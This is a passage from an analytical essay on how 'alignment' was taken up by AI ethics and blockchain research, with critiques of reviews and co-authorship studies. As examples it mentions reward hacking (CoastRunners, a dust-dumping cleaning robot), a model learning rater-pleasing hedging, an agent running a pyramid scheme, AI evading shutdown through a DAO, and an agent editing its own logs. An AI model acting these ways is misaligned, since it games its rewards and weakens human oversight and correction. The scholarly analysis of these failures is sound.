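According to Krueger, AI researchers began to use "alignment" for "getting LLMs [large language models] to do what we want", whereas the older problem was "getting LLMs to *want* to do what we want". A model that wants to do what we want may still fail because it lacks a skill, and a model that doesn't want to may still behave well as long as it expects someone to check its work.

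RLHF changes a language model's parameters, so it can affect both the text the model produces and its goals, if it has anything like goals. The reward model scores only the text. Training may strengthen a disposition to help people, since helpful answers tend to score well, but it may equally strengthen a disposition to write whatever raters like. When raters judge correctly, the two dispositions lead to the same answers and earn the same reward. They lead to different behavior when raters make mistakes or when the model acts outside the conditions of its training.

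The InstructGPT results give some evidence that the training produced a fairly general disposition to follow instructions, beyond changing isolated answers. OpenAI thought the training mainly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had, because it used so little computation. The success of the small model also suggests that GPT-3 often did poorly because it didn't use its abilities to help the user. More than 96% of the training data was in English, but InstructGPT could also follow instructions in other languages, although it sometimes replied in English.

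Other results look more like learning what raters reward. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that such hedging arose partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims. The model had apparently picked up the cautious style without learning when caution is appropriate. High ratings from contractors therefore don't establish that an AI system is trustworthy. Krueger calls the difficulty of finding this out the "assurance problem" and considers it potentially much harder than alignment.

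The distinction is easy to lose. Krueger insists on it, but later in the same essay explains intent alignment as "the AI behaves as intended", which describes what the AI does rather than what it tries to do, as Christiano's definition did.

### A word that each user fills in

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, argued that "alignment" had no shared definition. They borrowed the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's idea of an empty signifier, a term without a fixed meaning that lets people unite behind an agreeable goal while different groups compete to define it. They found researchers aligning AI with standards, wants, motives, intents, expectations, goals and several kinds of preference. Few people object to "alignment with human values" in the abstract, but disagreements appear when someone has to hire annotators and tell them what to look for.

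They propose instead to describe each dataset by two choices. Its designers can ask about quality in general or name particular traits, and they can define their terms in detail or let annotators interpret them. The table gives an example of each combination from the projects that Kirk and colleagues classified.

| | Broad: quality in general | Specific: named traits |
|---|---|---|
| **Prescriptive:** designers define the terms | Annotators choose the best summary, following a detailed account of what makes a summary good | Annotators judge how helpful an answer is, following a video and detailed instructions |
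| **Descriptive:** annotators interpret the terms | Internet users decide which of two chatbots gave the better answer | Annotators judge which answer is more helpful or harmless, without definitions |

The choice affects how researchers should treat disagreement between annotators. Disagreement is probably an error if the researchers prescribed a meaning, but it is part of the result if they wanted to learn what different people think. Kirk and colleagues don't recommend one cell over another, but they ask researchers to report which they chose and who the annotators were.

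"Empty" is probably too strong. Everything on their list concerns a match between an AI system and something people want or value, so readers can tell from the word "alignment" what kind of relation to expect, but not what the alignment target is. The framework helps to specify the target, but it doesn't address Krueger's distinction, because even a perfectly documented dataset records only which outputs people preferred.

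Later reviews have added counts to the argument. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), which cites Kirk and colleagues, annotates 94 papers on value alignment. It reports that 79% neither define nor describe values, 82% use preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% don't refer to a specific group whose values the system should follow. The 82% figure is partly a result of how the team chose the papers. They started from works that cite four influential papers on learning from human preferences, including the InstructGPT paper. The 79% figure is also uncertain, because pairs of annotators agreed on that question only 75% of the time, which is modestly better than chance when most answers are the same.

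Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion from a different sample, 281 papers on language processing from 2022 to 2025. Their annotators labelled each paper's target model behaviour, and the most common label was "underspecified". The annotators read only titles and abstracts, so some of these papers may be clearer in the full text. But Dönmez and Falenska also read the papers on values, morals and culture closely and found that many defined those terms loosely. They want researchers to specify the desired behaviour, the value or norm behind it, the method, and the theory that justifies these choices.

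*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) adds that researchers should specify the target in advance, because otherwise they can describe almost any harmful result as unintended and therefore misaligned. Specifying it in advance would make claims of alignment easier to test, whatever the target.

Some researchers have instead proposed widening the term. In *Scopes of Alignment*, Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) consider helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty too generic and propose three further dimensions. The first is competence, which includes the knowledge and skills a model needs for its intended purpose. Christiano had rejected definitions that fail to separate alignment from capability, but including competence makes sense for a company adapting a model to a particular job. The company wants a model that does the job and may not care why an unsuitable one fails.

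RLHF places almost no limit on what researchers can call alignment. Its loss function needs only a prompt and two answers, one of which somebody preferred, and it works the same way whether that person was judging kindness, brevity or obedience to a company's rules. Dönmez and Falenska's sample includes work on humour, verbosity and compliance with an organisation's stated values. Researchers in other fields could therefore apply a working method to their own targets. They could also use the name without the method, since under the textbook definition any desired behaviour can count as a human expectation, and a developer can pursue it without training a model.

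## How AI ethics took up the term

RLHF relies on people to judge a model's answers, but it doesn't specify which people should judge or what they should care about. Researchers in AI ethics, who study how AI systems harm people and how those systems should behave, had long argued about similar choices, mostly in terms of fairness, accountability and transparency. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, offered a way to treat these choices as part of alignment.

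### Which values, and how to instil them

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divides the alignment problem into a technical part and a normative part. The technical part is how to encode values or principles in an AI system so that it reliably does what it ought to do. This includes the original technical problem. One of Gabriel's examples is an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners that circled to collect points and never finished the race. The normative part is which values or principles, if any, people ought to encode.

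Two years earlier, Christiano had treated what an operator ought to want as a separate question from alignment. Gabriel's division made that question part of alignment, so a philosopher could work on alignment without training a model.

Gabriel also asks whether engineers can solve the technical part first and leave the philosophy until later. He doubts the "simple thesis", his name for the view that they can build the system and then "load" whatever values they like. A reinforcement learning agent pursues total reward, much as utilitarianism judges actions by the total happiness they produce, so utilitarian values may be relatively easy to encode. Rights are harder to encode because they are supposed to rule out certain actions regardless of the total.

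Suppose a designer subtracts 100 points whenever an agent reads someone's private messages without permission. The agent will still read them whenever it expects to gain more than 100 points, so the penalty doesn't make privacy a right. Gabriel notes that the most promising method for forbidding an action outright requires the designer to specify the constraint completely in advance, and even then the agent tends to respect it only approximately.

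In RLHF, a rater who thinks an answer violates somebody's rights has the same effect on the training as one who finds it slightly dull. This weakens the case for the simple thesis, which RLHF may seem to support because it can learn from any set of rankings.

Designers can't avoid the normative question by having a system learn its values from people, either. If the system imitates a moral expert, someone has to choose the expert. If it infers values from records of how people behave, someone has to decide whether to include the behaviour of sociopaths. Gabriel argues that data about what people do or believe can't settle what an AI system ought to do, because people may be mistaken about what is right.

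Gabriel distinguishes six possible alignment targets: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (what people's choices show they prefer), ideal preferences (roughly, what they would prefer if they were well informed and reasoned well), interests and values. Gabriel favours principles that combine these. Because people disagree about morality, Gabriel sees the main task as finding fair principles that they can endorse despite their disagreements, rather than identifying the one true moral theory.

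Others soon built on this work. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, point out that most technical discussion concerns one person and one agent, and call for more thought about aligning AI with the values of a whole society. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) adopts Gabriel's two-part division but argues that the real cause of value alignment problems is asymmetric information, where one party knows something that the other doesn't. This is close to the principal-agent problem that Shapiro and Shachter started from in 2002.

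### Thick, socioaffective and decolonial alignment

Ethicists have since added various adjectives to "alignment". The sociologist Alondra Nelson called for "thick alignment" in 2023. In a lecture at Oxford, she described the usual approach as "much too narrow a response to the challenges that we face with AI", according to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Overview of the Ethics in AI Annual Lecture with Alondra Nelson*.

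The word "thick" comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, by way of the anthropologist Clifford Geertz. A thin description of a wink records that an eyelid moved, while a thick one also explains whether the person was flirting, sharing a secret or making fun of someone else's wink. *Culture in the Code* (2026) claims that current alignment often relies on thin methods, whereas thick alignment would study how people's values arise and what they mean.

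RLHF is open to this criticism. Two raters may both reject a joke, one because it isn't funny and the other because it mocks their religion, and the dataset will record both rejections the same way. But thin description has its uses, and *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025) cites the anthropologist John Jackson, who defends it as a starting point for research. The paper also applies the thick/thin contrast to the evaluation of AI-generated images, so researchers can use Nelson's idea without calling their work alignment.

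A related variant is cultural alignment. *'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025) also borrows from Geertz, and asks for "thick outputs" that reflect formality, hierarchy and implicit meaning as well as getting the facts right. It argues that a model could represent a culture very well, and be able to produce such outputs, and still not be aligned with that culture. What is appropriate depends on the situation, so a general benchmark can't establish cultural alignment. Christiano also separated knowledge from alignment, but under his intent alignment a well-meaning chatbot that misjudges how formal to be is still aligned and has made a mistake, while under cultural alignment the same mistake is a failure of alignment.

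In 2025, Hannah Rose Kirk, Gabriel and others proposed "socioaffective alignment", which concerns the relationships people form with AI systems. Their central claim is that a user's preferences change during such a relationship, partly because of the system. A companion chatbot could therefore satisfy all its user's current wishes after helping to create them. Dai similarly worried about systems that do what people want while corrupting their values.

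Decolonial alignment is about who has the power to choose the values a model is aligned with. Kush Varshney, who also led the work on widening the term in *Scopes of Alignment*, argued in 2024 that even open access to the alignment of language models may "be colonial if the cost of access is too high" (quoted in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, a large review by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026). If only rich companies can afford to adjust a model, communities elsewhere have to live with the values those companies chose, even if nobody has formally excluded them.

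These proposals still concern whether an AI system's conduct matches something people value, so they fall within the meaning the term had from Shapiro and Shachter to Christiano. They mostly contribute to the normative part of Gabriel's problem. None explains how to make a system pursue the better target once somebody has found it.

### Who writes papers with whom

If the term had spread through joint work, AI safety researchers and AI ethicists would often have written papers together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often they do. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and narrowed them to 11,831 by searching for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. In a trial on 225 papers, the safety list wrongly matched 41% of the papers it should have rejected, and the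 ethics list 56%. Roytburg and Miller therefore had a language model judge whether each paper was mainly about AI safety or AI ethics, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

They then scored each paper by its keywords:

score = safety matches / (safety matches + ethics matches)

Papers with a score of 1 are "pure safety" (44.6% of the papers), those with a score of 0 are "pure ethics" (45.9%), and the rest are "mixed" (9.5%). Roytburg and Miller scored authors in the same way, by combining the scores of their papers. They then built a co-authorship network by linking authors who had written a paper together. They left out everyone with only one paper in the collection, so the network contains 4,564 people.

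They used null models, which are randomised versions of the network, to see what chance alone would produce. One keeps all the links but shuffles the safety and ethics labels among the authors.

| Result | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Links that join authors of the same group | 83.1% | not reported |
| Safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |
| Safety–ethics paths that pass through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
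| Safety–ethics paths that pass through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |

Roytburg and Miller conclude that a deep structural divide separates the two communities and argue for closing it. The figures point to some separation, but less clearly than this conclusion suggests.

The first row gives the network's homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group. Oddly, the overall figure of 83.1% is higher than the figure for safety researchers (73.5%) and the figure for ethics researchers (68.2%). This is possible because a link between the two groups lowers both groups' figures but counts only once in the overall total. Suppose there are 100 such links. The two group figures then imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics:

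safety: 277 / (277 + 100) = 73.5%

ethics: 214 / (214 + 100) = 68.2%

overall: (277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%

The arithmetic works only if there are just two groups, yet 2,328 of the 4,564 authors (51%) are mixed, and Roytburg and Miller don't explain how they handled them. They can't have left them out, because homophily would then be 100%. A joint paper's keywords count towards both authors' scores, so if a pure safety author and a pure ethics author wrote a paper together, at least one of them would become mixed. Presumably Roytburg and Miller assigned each mixed author to the side with more matches. If so, the 83.1% doesn't measure collaboration between people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", as they say it does.

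The scoring also builds some homophily into the result. Suppose two people have written one safety paper together and two other papers each, choosing the topics of the others by coin toss. If the majority of a person's papers decides the label, each has a three in four chance of counting as a safety researcher. They will get the same label 62.5% of the time, compared with the 50% that chance would suggest, even though neither prefers to work with their own group. The effect is stronger for people who write most of their papers together. Shuffling the labels among authors removes both this built-in resemblance and any real preference, so the test can't distinguish the two. A real preference is still likely, since people tend to work with others in their specialism. But that is true of most specialisms, and the study doesn't compare these subfields with another pair in AI.

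Keyword matching can also mislabel authors when the two fields share vocabulary. The safety list includes "value misalignment" and "AI alignment research", so an ethicist who starts using either phrase is counted as a mixed author, even without any contact with safety researchers. The list also includes "explainability", which ethicists use too, and general terms such as "testing" and "validation". One match is enough to make an author mixed, so the label becomes more likely with every paper. If each paper had an independent 9.5% chance of being mixed, 39% of authors with five papers would be mixed even if they never changed field. The 51% therefore doesn't show that half of these researchers work on both subjects.

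Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the two groups. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. The figure is still 52.9% when the labels are random, because prolific authors are on most short paths in a co-authorship network whatever they write about. So only about five percentage points of the 58.0% can have anything to do with safety and ethics.

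The claim that these connections are extremely fragile has the same weakness. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the top 1%'s share of the paths fell to zero, but it did so with shuffled labels too. The top 5%'s share fell from 88.1% to 81.8%, and with shuffled labels it fell further, from 86.4% to 77.5%.

The figure for five steps, where each step links an author to a co-author, is better evidence of separation. At that distance, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, fewer than the 21.5% that random labels would predict. But the appendix also gives the figures within each group, which are 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers and only 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers. An ethicist is therefore slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of another ethicist. Within seven steps, 33.8% of safety–ethics pairs are connected,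 compared with an average of 34.8% within the groups, and the difference isn't statistically significant.

The 21.5% baseline may also be too high. Shuffling labels doesn't change who is linked to whom, so it should give roughly the average over all pairs. For the 1,233 pure safety and 1,003 pure ethics authors, that average is 18.6%. The difference of about three percentage points may come from mixed authors, who tend to have more papers and therefore more links, and who can receive a safety or ethics label in the shuffle. The version that Roytburg and Miller published in 2026 gives the same figures and includes links to their code and data, so someone could check this.

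Much of what the study counts as safety research isn't about alignment in any sense. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used a language model to reclassify 4,317 of the same papers under a narrower definition of safety, focused on misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk. The new labels matched 81.1% of the original ethics labels but only 27.3% of the safety labels. Of the papers originally labeled safety, 31.0% were reclassified as reliability and explanation, and 32.1% as general machine learning. Silva and Oduro checked the categories that Roytburg and Miller's language model had assigned, not the keyword scores used to build the network. Still, the result suggests that the network partly measures the distance between ethicists and people who work on topics such as robustness.

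Co-authorship is also only one form of contact. Roytburg and Miller chose it over citations, which they considered a noisier sign of engagement, so their result is not "citation homophily". But people can pick up a term by reading. Gabriel's paper has a single author, so it would add no links to a co-authorship network, but it cites Christiano and other technical researchers on reward hacking and on how to evaluate systems more capable than people.

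### Where the two fields meet

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's review examines what papers discuss instead of who wrote them. It covers 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from safety research. A language model scored each paper on how much it engages with the other field and how much it combines the concerns of both. About 95.4% of the papers scored low on both scales.

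Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this "disengagement" and define it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the scores can't show that anyone refused. Someone writing about errors in facial recognition may have no reason to mention loss of control over AI. The scores are also somewhat uncertain. When the two researchers scored 272 of the papers themselves, agreement was modest at first (0.48 and 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores.

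In 59 of the remaining 163 papers, researchers try to connect the two fields, and in another 32 they attack the other field's approach. Moral reasoning is a topic in about 31% of each group, and reward modelling is a topic in 25% of the connecting papers and 38% of the attacking ones. Each topic appears in 10% of the disengaged papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that value alignment is "where the two fields meet most directly".

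Researchers who connect the fields typically apply a technical method, such as reward modelling, to an ethical question, such as whose values a system should follow. In Gabriel's terms, they work on both parts of the problem at once. Their opponents doubt that anyone can combine contested values into a single alignment target. Most papers on these topics don't address this debate. On moral reasoning, the two groups account for 28 papers, compared with roughly 330 that don't address it.

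Alignment also seems to be a minor topic within AI ethics as a whole. *Charting the Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Qiu, Cheng and Huang, 2025) analysed 6,084 articles that mention artificial intelligence and ethics in their titles, abstracts or keywords. The core themes in its summary include algorithmic fairness, privacy, self-driving cars, medicine and education, but not alignment. The journal with the second most articles in the collection is *BMJ Open*, a medical journal.

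Silva and Oduro found a similar difference in vocabulary among 6,408 safety and ethics papers from ten conferences. "Alignment" is one of the most frequent words for describing harm in the abstracts of safety papers. The most frequent words in ethics abstracts include "privacy", "bias" and "unfair", but not "alignment". Only 8.8% of the safety papers use the vocabulary of ethics.

The term "alignment" has probably spread further in AI ethics than collaboration with AI safety researchers has, because an ethicist can adopt the term without a co-author in AI safety, as Gabriel did. The evidence is indirect, since no study has counted uses of "alignment" and joint papers in the same collection. The term's spread has also been limited, as most ethicists still describe their work in terms of fairness, privacy or bias. Those who do write about alignment, from Gabriel to Varshney, have changed what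 AI should be aligned with and who should choose it, but they still ask how an AI system should behave.

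## How blockchain research took up the term

Ethicists who write about alignment have mostly proposed different things for an AI system to be aligned with. Some blockchain researchers have applied the term to the records people keep about an AI system and the votes they hold on its rules.

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies. The computers add a new record only when enough of them agree on it, and changing an old one would mean taking over a majority of the network, according to *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026). Bitcoin, the best-known example, records payments without a bank. A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain. It can hold money and pay it out automatically, and in most cases even its creator can't alter it after release, as Marino and Juels explain in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates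 New Vectors* (2025). A buyer and a seller who don't trust each other could use one to hold the payment until a courier confirms delivery.

### Incentive alignment

Blockchain designers already used the word "alignment". Nobody is in charge of a public blockchain, so its designers assume that participants will look after their own interests. The designers therefore try to write rules that reward honesty. Economists call this incentive alignment, and it is a standard answer to the principal-agent problem. For example, a company pays its managers partly in shares so that they gain when the owners gain.

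Suppose a blockchain needs the daily price of wheat from outside reporters. It pays each of them $10 per report and holds a deposit of $1,000 from each. A reporter could make $300 by giving a false price, but would then have a 50% chance of losing the deposit. On average, a false report earns:

$10 + $300 − 0.5 × $1,000 = −$190

An honest report earns $10, so a reporter who cares only about money will tell the truth. The deposit changes the reporter's behavior, but the reporter still wants only money. AI alignment in the original technical sense is about the goals a system pursues.

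Incentives might still help to manage AI agents. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of work that combines the two technologies, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) suggest building markets for agents in which "desirable outcomes arise when self-interested parties optimize their own objectives within the rules". But a deposit deters only an agent that minds losing it. Designers can usually count on people to care about money, but with an AI agent they would have to know what it pursues, which is uncertain.

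The economic phrase probably made "alignment" an easy word for blockchain researchers to adopt, though nobody seems to have traced the borrowing. Contact between the fields goes back at least to 4 July 2016, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, published *Why Cryptoeconomics and X-Risk Researchers Should Listen to Each Other More* (Buterin, 2016), an essay on existential risk, or "x-risk". Three years later, *Safe AGI via Distributed Ledger Technology* (Carlson, 2019) listed "AI value alignment" as a keyword. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system at least as capable as a person in every area. In the abstract of a later version, *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (2019), Carlson argues that smart contracts are necessary because AI will evolve too fast for people to monitor.

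### What the main review collected

In July 2025, Alexander Neulinger, a doctoral student in Vienna, and five colleagues published *Is Blockchain the Future of AI Alignment?*, a systematic literature review and the most ambitious attempt to connect the two fields. The review adds competence to value alignment, defining AI alignment as developing systems that do their tasks effectively and also "operate in a way that is compatible with human values and ethical principles".

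The team searched Scopus for records that matched three groups of terms. Written out from their description, the search string was:

(blockchain OR DLT OR "distributed ledger")

AND ("artificial intelligence" OR AI OR "machine learning" OR ML)

AND (ethic OR ethics OR "AI safety" OR "AI alignment" OR "human values")

The terms within each group are alternatives, so a paper that mentioned ethics didn't have to mention alignment. Adding "AI alignment" to a group could therefore only let more papers in. The team also searched all fields of each record, not just titles, abstracts and keywords. A study of hospital records on a blockchain could match the search by mentioning machine learning and the approval of an ethics committee. To restrict the results to papers about alignment, the team would have had to put the alignment terms in a separate group.

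A string this broad favours recall over precision, and the team discarded more than 99% of what it found.

| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Scopus search on 28 May 2024 | 7,110 |
| After checks on language, keywords and type of publication | 219 |
| After 22 students screened for quality and relevance | 64 |
| After the team removed papers that were unavailable, too short or not relevant enough | 46 |

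The largest cut removed 97% of the records by requiring English, an accepted type of publication and a keyword from each group, which is hard to explain because the search had already imposed all three conditions. Perhaps the team searched fewer fields for the keywords the second time. At the next stage, a paper had to answer at least one of seven research questions. Six mention alignment, and the seventh is about how far blockchain can help to develop "ethical AI for specific applications".

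The review doesn't include a count of how many of the 46 papers present themselves as work on alignment, but the titles in its reference list allow a rough one. Only one of the 46 titles contains the word "alignment", and it belongs to a poster by Neulinger, the review's first author. Ten titles mention AI, and 33 mention blockchains or distributed ledgers. The papers include studies of traceability in a fruit supply chain, the ethical sourcing of minerals, and organ donation.

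Titles are only a rough guide to whether a paper is about alignment. Carlson's paper, one of the 46, is certainly about alignment, though its title doesn't use the word. Another paper discusses a set of AI principles that includes value alignment. Still, McKinlay and colleagues required every paper in their review to offer some definition of value alignment, and most of these 46 would probably have failed that test.

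The team then used topic modelling, a statistical method that groups documents by the words that tend to occur together. It produced five topics:

- how to keep data private, secure and fairly used
- supply chains and humanitarian work that use blockchains
- research on the ethics of blockchain and AI
- governance, healthcare and the use of AI in companies
- the social and ethical side of blockchain

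The last is the largest, with more than 20 papers. According to the review, this reflects a field "still prioritizing foundational alignment discourse" over particular applications. The reviewers thereby relabel papers on the social ethics of blockchain as papers on alignment, though most of the titles do not describe them that way. A note under one of the review's tables explains that it uses "AI alignment" in "a broader sense" that includes AI safety and similar topics, but someone who reads only the title and abstract will miss it.

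In the abstract, the team also claims that its framework "demonstrates" that combining blockchain with AI alignment "can substantially enhance robustness". The framework classifies the 46 papers by whether they deal mainly with technical design (8 papers), a particular industry or organisation (14) or society as a whole (24). The review's quantitative results cover the papers' dates, topics and tone, including how optimistic each one sounds, so neither they nor the framework could show that any AI system became more robust.

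Later in the same article, the team writes that "only a few studies propose criteria or metrics" for assessing blockchain-based alignment, which leaves open how to measure whether it works. That admission fits the evidence much better than the abstract does. Penn State's question-and-answer piece, *Can the tech behind crypto help align AI with human values?*, goes further than the abstract. In it, co-author Dusan Ramljak says the team "reviewed more than 7,000 studies", but that is how many results the search returned, and the team analysed 46 of them.

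### Who gives the feedback and who votes

A few papers argue directly that blockchains could help with alignment. In *Is Decentralized AI Safer?* (2022), Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan describe the alignment problem as the questions of how to develop AGI in line with human preferences and who decides which preferences come first. All three worked at Algovera, which uses blockchain to fund AI projects and paid for the paper.

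A model that learns from human feedback tends towards the views of the particular people who give it, as InstructGPT did with its 40 or so contractors. Clifton and colleagues expect an open, decentralised network to bring in more varied groups. This could change how a model behaves, so it is an argument about alignment. But the blockchain contributes little beyond coordinating and paying the raters, and a company could recruit a varied group without one. Blockchain communities are also not especially varied. The paper cites an informal survey of decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups that vote on decisions and use smart contracts to carry them out, in which 79% of the 422 participants were men aged 20 to 40.

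Another argument comes closer to the technical problem. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system tries to infer from people's behaviour what reward they are pursuing. Clifton and colleagues argue that blockchains would give such a system more data, because people could sell access to their private data and because financial transactions would be public. More data may well help, but the system would still need a way to interpret it. Someone who buys cigarettes every day may want to smoke or may want to quit, and another year of receipts wouldn't show which. Gabriel's objection also applies, since people's behaviour can't establish what an AI system ought to do.

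The paper acknowledges several risks. One person can open many accounts to get extra votes, which is known as a Sybil attack. A DAO that asks its members to vote on dangerous research has to tell them about it, and any of them could leak it. An AI system that ran its own DAO could earn money and would be hard to shut down.

The poster *Towards Blockchain-Based AI Alignment Using a Proof of Personhood Consensus Mechanism* (Neulinger, 2023) addresses the problem of fake voters. It proposes that people should vote on the rules for AI, but AI agents should not. According to the 2025 review, voters would prove that they are human, for example through a government identity check combined with biometric features. The blockchain would then accept votes only from verified people.

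Even if only humans can vote, a small group that votes together can beat a larger one that doesn't. If 60 people split evenly between three acceptable rules, each rule gets 20 votes, and 30 malicious voters who all choose a fourth rule win with a third of the total. *Society Protect* (Neulinger, Sparer and colleagues, 2024) proposes an anonymous voting mechanism for "AI alignment rules" that is meant to let the uncoordinated majority win in such cases, and uses a simulation to measure which rule wins. The simulation doesn't test whether an AI system would follow the winning rule, which is what "alignment" originally referred to.

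The proposal also depends on being able to tell people from machines. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) considers a milder rule that would limit AI agents to a fixed share of the voting power, but even this requires a reliable way to identify AI voters, which no current standard guarantees. *Personhood credentials* (2024), by a large group of researchers, says its co-authors disagree on how to verify that someone is human, whether through government documents, biometrics or networks of people who vouch for each other. Nor would any credential stop a verified human from voting as a chatbot advised.

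There is some evidence that public votes can change how a model behaves. Allen and colleagues describe the Collective Constitutional AI project, in which members of the public suggested and voted on principles for a language model. The developers then trained the model on the chosen principles, and it showed less social bias than one trained on a standard set. Allen and colleagues conclude that community governance of alignment "has been explored but not put into practice", partly because AI companies have little incentive to give up control.

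### A faulty robot with a perfect record

The cleaning robot that earns one point for each gram of dust shows what a ledger can and can't do. Suppose the room again starts with 50 grams on the floor, but sensors now record on a blockchain each time the robot picks up or drops dust, and a smart contract awards the points. The robot cleans the room and empties its bag onto the carpet ten times.

| Entry | Action | Dust on the floor | Total points |
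|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collects 50 g | 0 g | 50 |
| 2 | Empties 50 g onto the carpet | 50 g | 50 |
| 3 | Collects 50 g | 0 g | 100 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 19 | Collects 50 g | 0 g | 500 |
| 20 | Empties 50 g onto the carpet | 50 g | 500 |

Every entry is accurate. The manufacturer can't delete the embarrassing ones, and the owner can't add to them later. If the two disagree about how often the robot emptied its bag, they can settle it by checking the ledger. If the household chose the points rule by a vote, the ledger can also show that only its members voted and that nobody has changed the rule since.

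But the faulty rule is still in force. If the robot keeps learning from these points, it will keep emptying its bag. The smart contract makes the fault slightly worse, because it awards points exactly as the rule specifies and nobody may be able to change the rule.

An owner who reads the ledger might spot the fault from the even-numbered entries and correct it with a new rule that subtracts a point for each gram the robot drops. Ten rounds of cleaning and emptying would then earn nothing, while cleaning the room once and stopping would earn 50 points.

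Even that depends on what the sensors record. If they had registered only the dust going into the bag, as the original reward did, the ledger would show 500 grams collected and no sign of a problem. Clifton and colleagues mention a robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess, so it covers its eyes. Its ledger would hold a permanent, tamper-proof record of a clean room, even though the mess was still there.

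The same limits apply to language models. Allen and colleagues call it a misconception that recording a model's training data and outputs on a blockchain makes the model trustworthy. A developer can record a false account of the data. Even a true account wouldn't determine how the model behaves, because that also depends on the training procedure and the computing environment. Training usually involves chance, so an auditor can't count on getting the same model by repeating it. Special hardware or cryptographic proofs can establish that a certain model produced a certain answer, but not that the answer deserves trust. They write, "Blockchains, however, make transactions transparent, not reasoning." The concession is more convincing because most of them belong to an industry-funded research initiative on cryptocurrencies.

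Blockchains are also poorly suited to storing AI systems. Witt, Teles Fortes and colleagues (2024), in *Blockchain and Artificial Intelligence*, note that Ethereum adds a block of some kilobytes every 12 seconds, which every computer in the network has to process. A large model won't fit, so developers typically store it elsewhere and record a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, on the blockchain. The hash shows whether someone has altered the file, but not what the model will do. Witt and colleagues studied the largest projects that combine blockchain and AI, mostly those with tokens worth more than $10 million in total. They sorted the projects into four groups by how closely the two technologies were connected, and concluded that real applications "remain in their infancy". Many of the projects rent out computing power or trade in data.

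Smart contracts can also block actions, which a record cannot do. Marino and Juels mention an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde that meant to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. If a smart contract had held the agent's money and refused any payment above $1,000, it would have blocked the transfer. Such a cap works whether the cause is an error or a bad goal. It is a form of what Christiano called control, because it limits the agent without changing what the agent is trying to do.

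*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes AI alignment as a prerequisite for using agents where the stakes are high, then turns to methods for checking their behaviour against formal rules. A cap on payments is easy to state as a rule, but most of what people want from an agent is not. The paper notes the difficulty of writing rules that are precise enough to verify and flexible enough to let agents do legitimate work. The designers of the cleaning robot had much the same difficulty with its reward.

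Some blockchain researchers do use the term in its technical sense. Marino and Juels separate cases where developers specify the wrong objective from cases where they specify the right one but the system fails to learn it in training. In their example, an owner tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings, and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The victims may have no way to stop it, because the ledger is permanent and nobody can delete the contract.

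### Why records and votes might still matter

People who call this work alignment can reasonably reply that nobody can correct a system without accurate information about what it did. Soares and Fallenstein counted cooperation with correction as part of the original alignment problem. A company may have reasons to edit its logs after an accident, and a capable agent with access to its own logs might do the same. Clifton and colleagues compare a public ledger of AI accidents to the sharing of safety data in aviation, which has helped make flying safer. The rules also need to be legitimate, because a system that perfectly obeys rules chosen in secret by one person could be more dangerous than one that obeys them badly.

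All of this is right, and any serious system of oversight needs trustworthy records and fair votes. But these don't necessarily align anything by themselves, and they don't always need a blockchain. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that none of the voting methods they discuss requires one. An ordinary log kept by an independent auditor would serve many of the same purposes, so a blockchain is most useful when the parties can't agree on anyone to keep the log.

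On a blockchain, a vote can directly change the program it concerns, but a language model runs elsewhere, and its developer can ignore the result. Allen and colleagues suggest that developers could put down a deposit and lose it if they fail to prove that they trained the model as the voters decided. This is again incentive alignment, applied to the developer. Their scheme would require proofs of how a model was trained, and existing proof methods are far from able to handle the largest models. Even with such proofs, somebody would have to find a training method that makes a model pursue what the voters chose.

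For now, blockchain records of AI decisions may be most useful to regulators. In *Blockchain as a Platform for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency*, Akther, Arobee and colleagues (2025) propose that every decision by an AI system should be recorded on a blockchain, partly so that companies can demonstrate compliance. They hope this will keep AI systems "accountable, ethical, and aligned with regulatory standards". Here "aligned" refers to meeting regulations, and the company has to satisfy the regulator.

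## How regulatory compliance work took up the term

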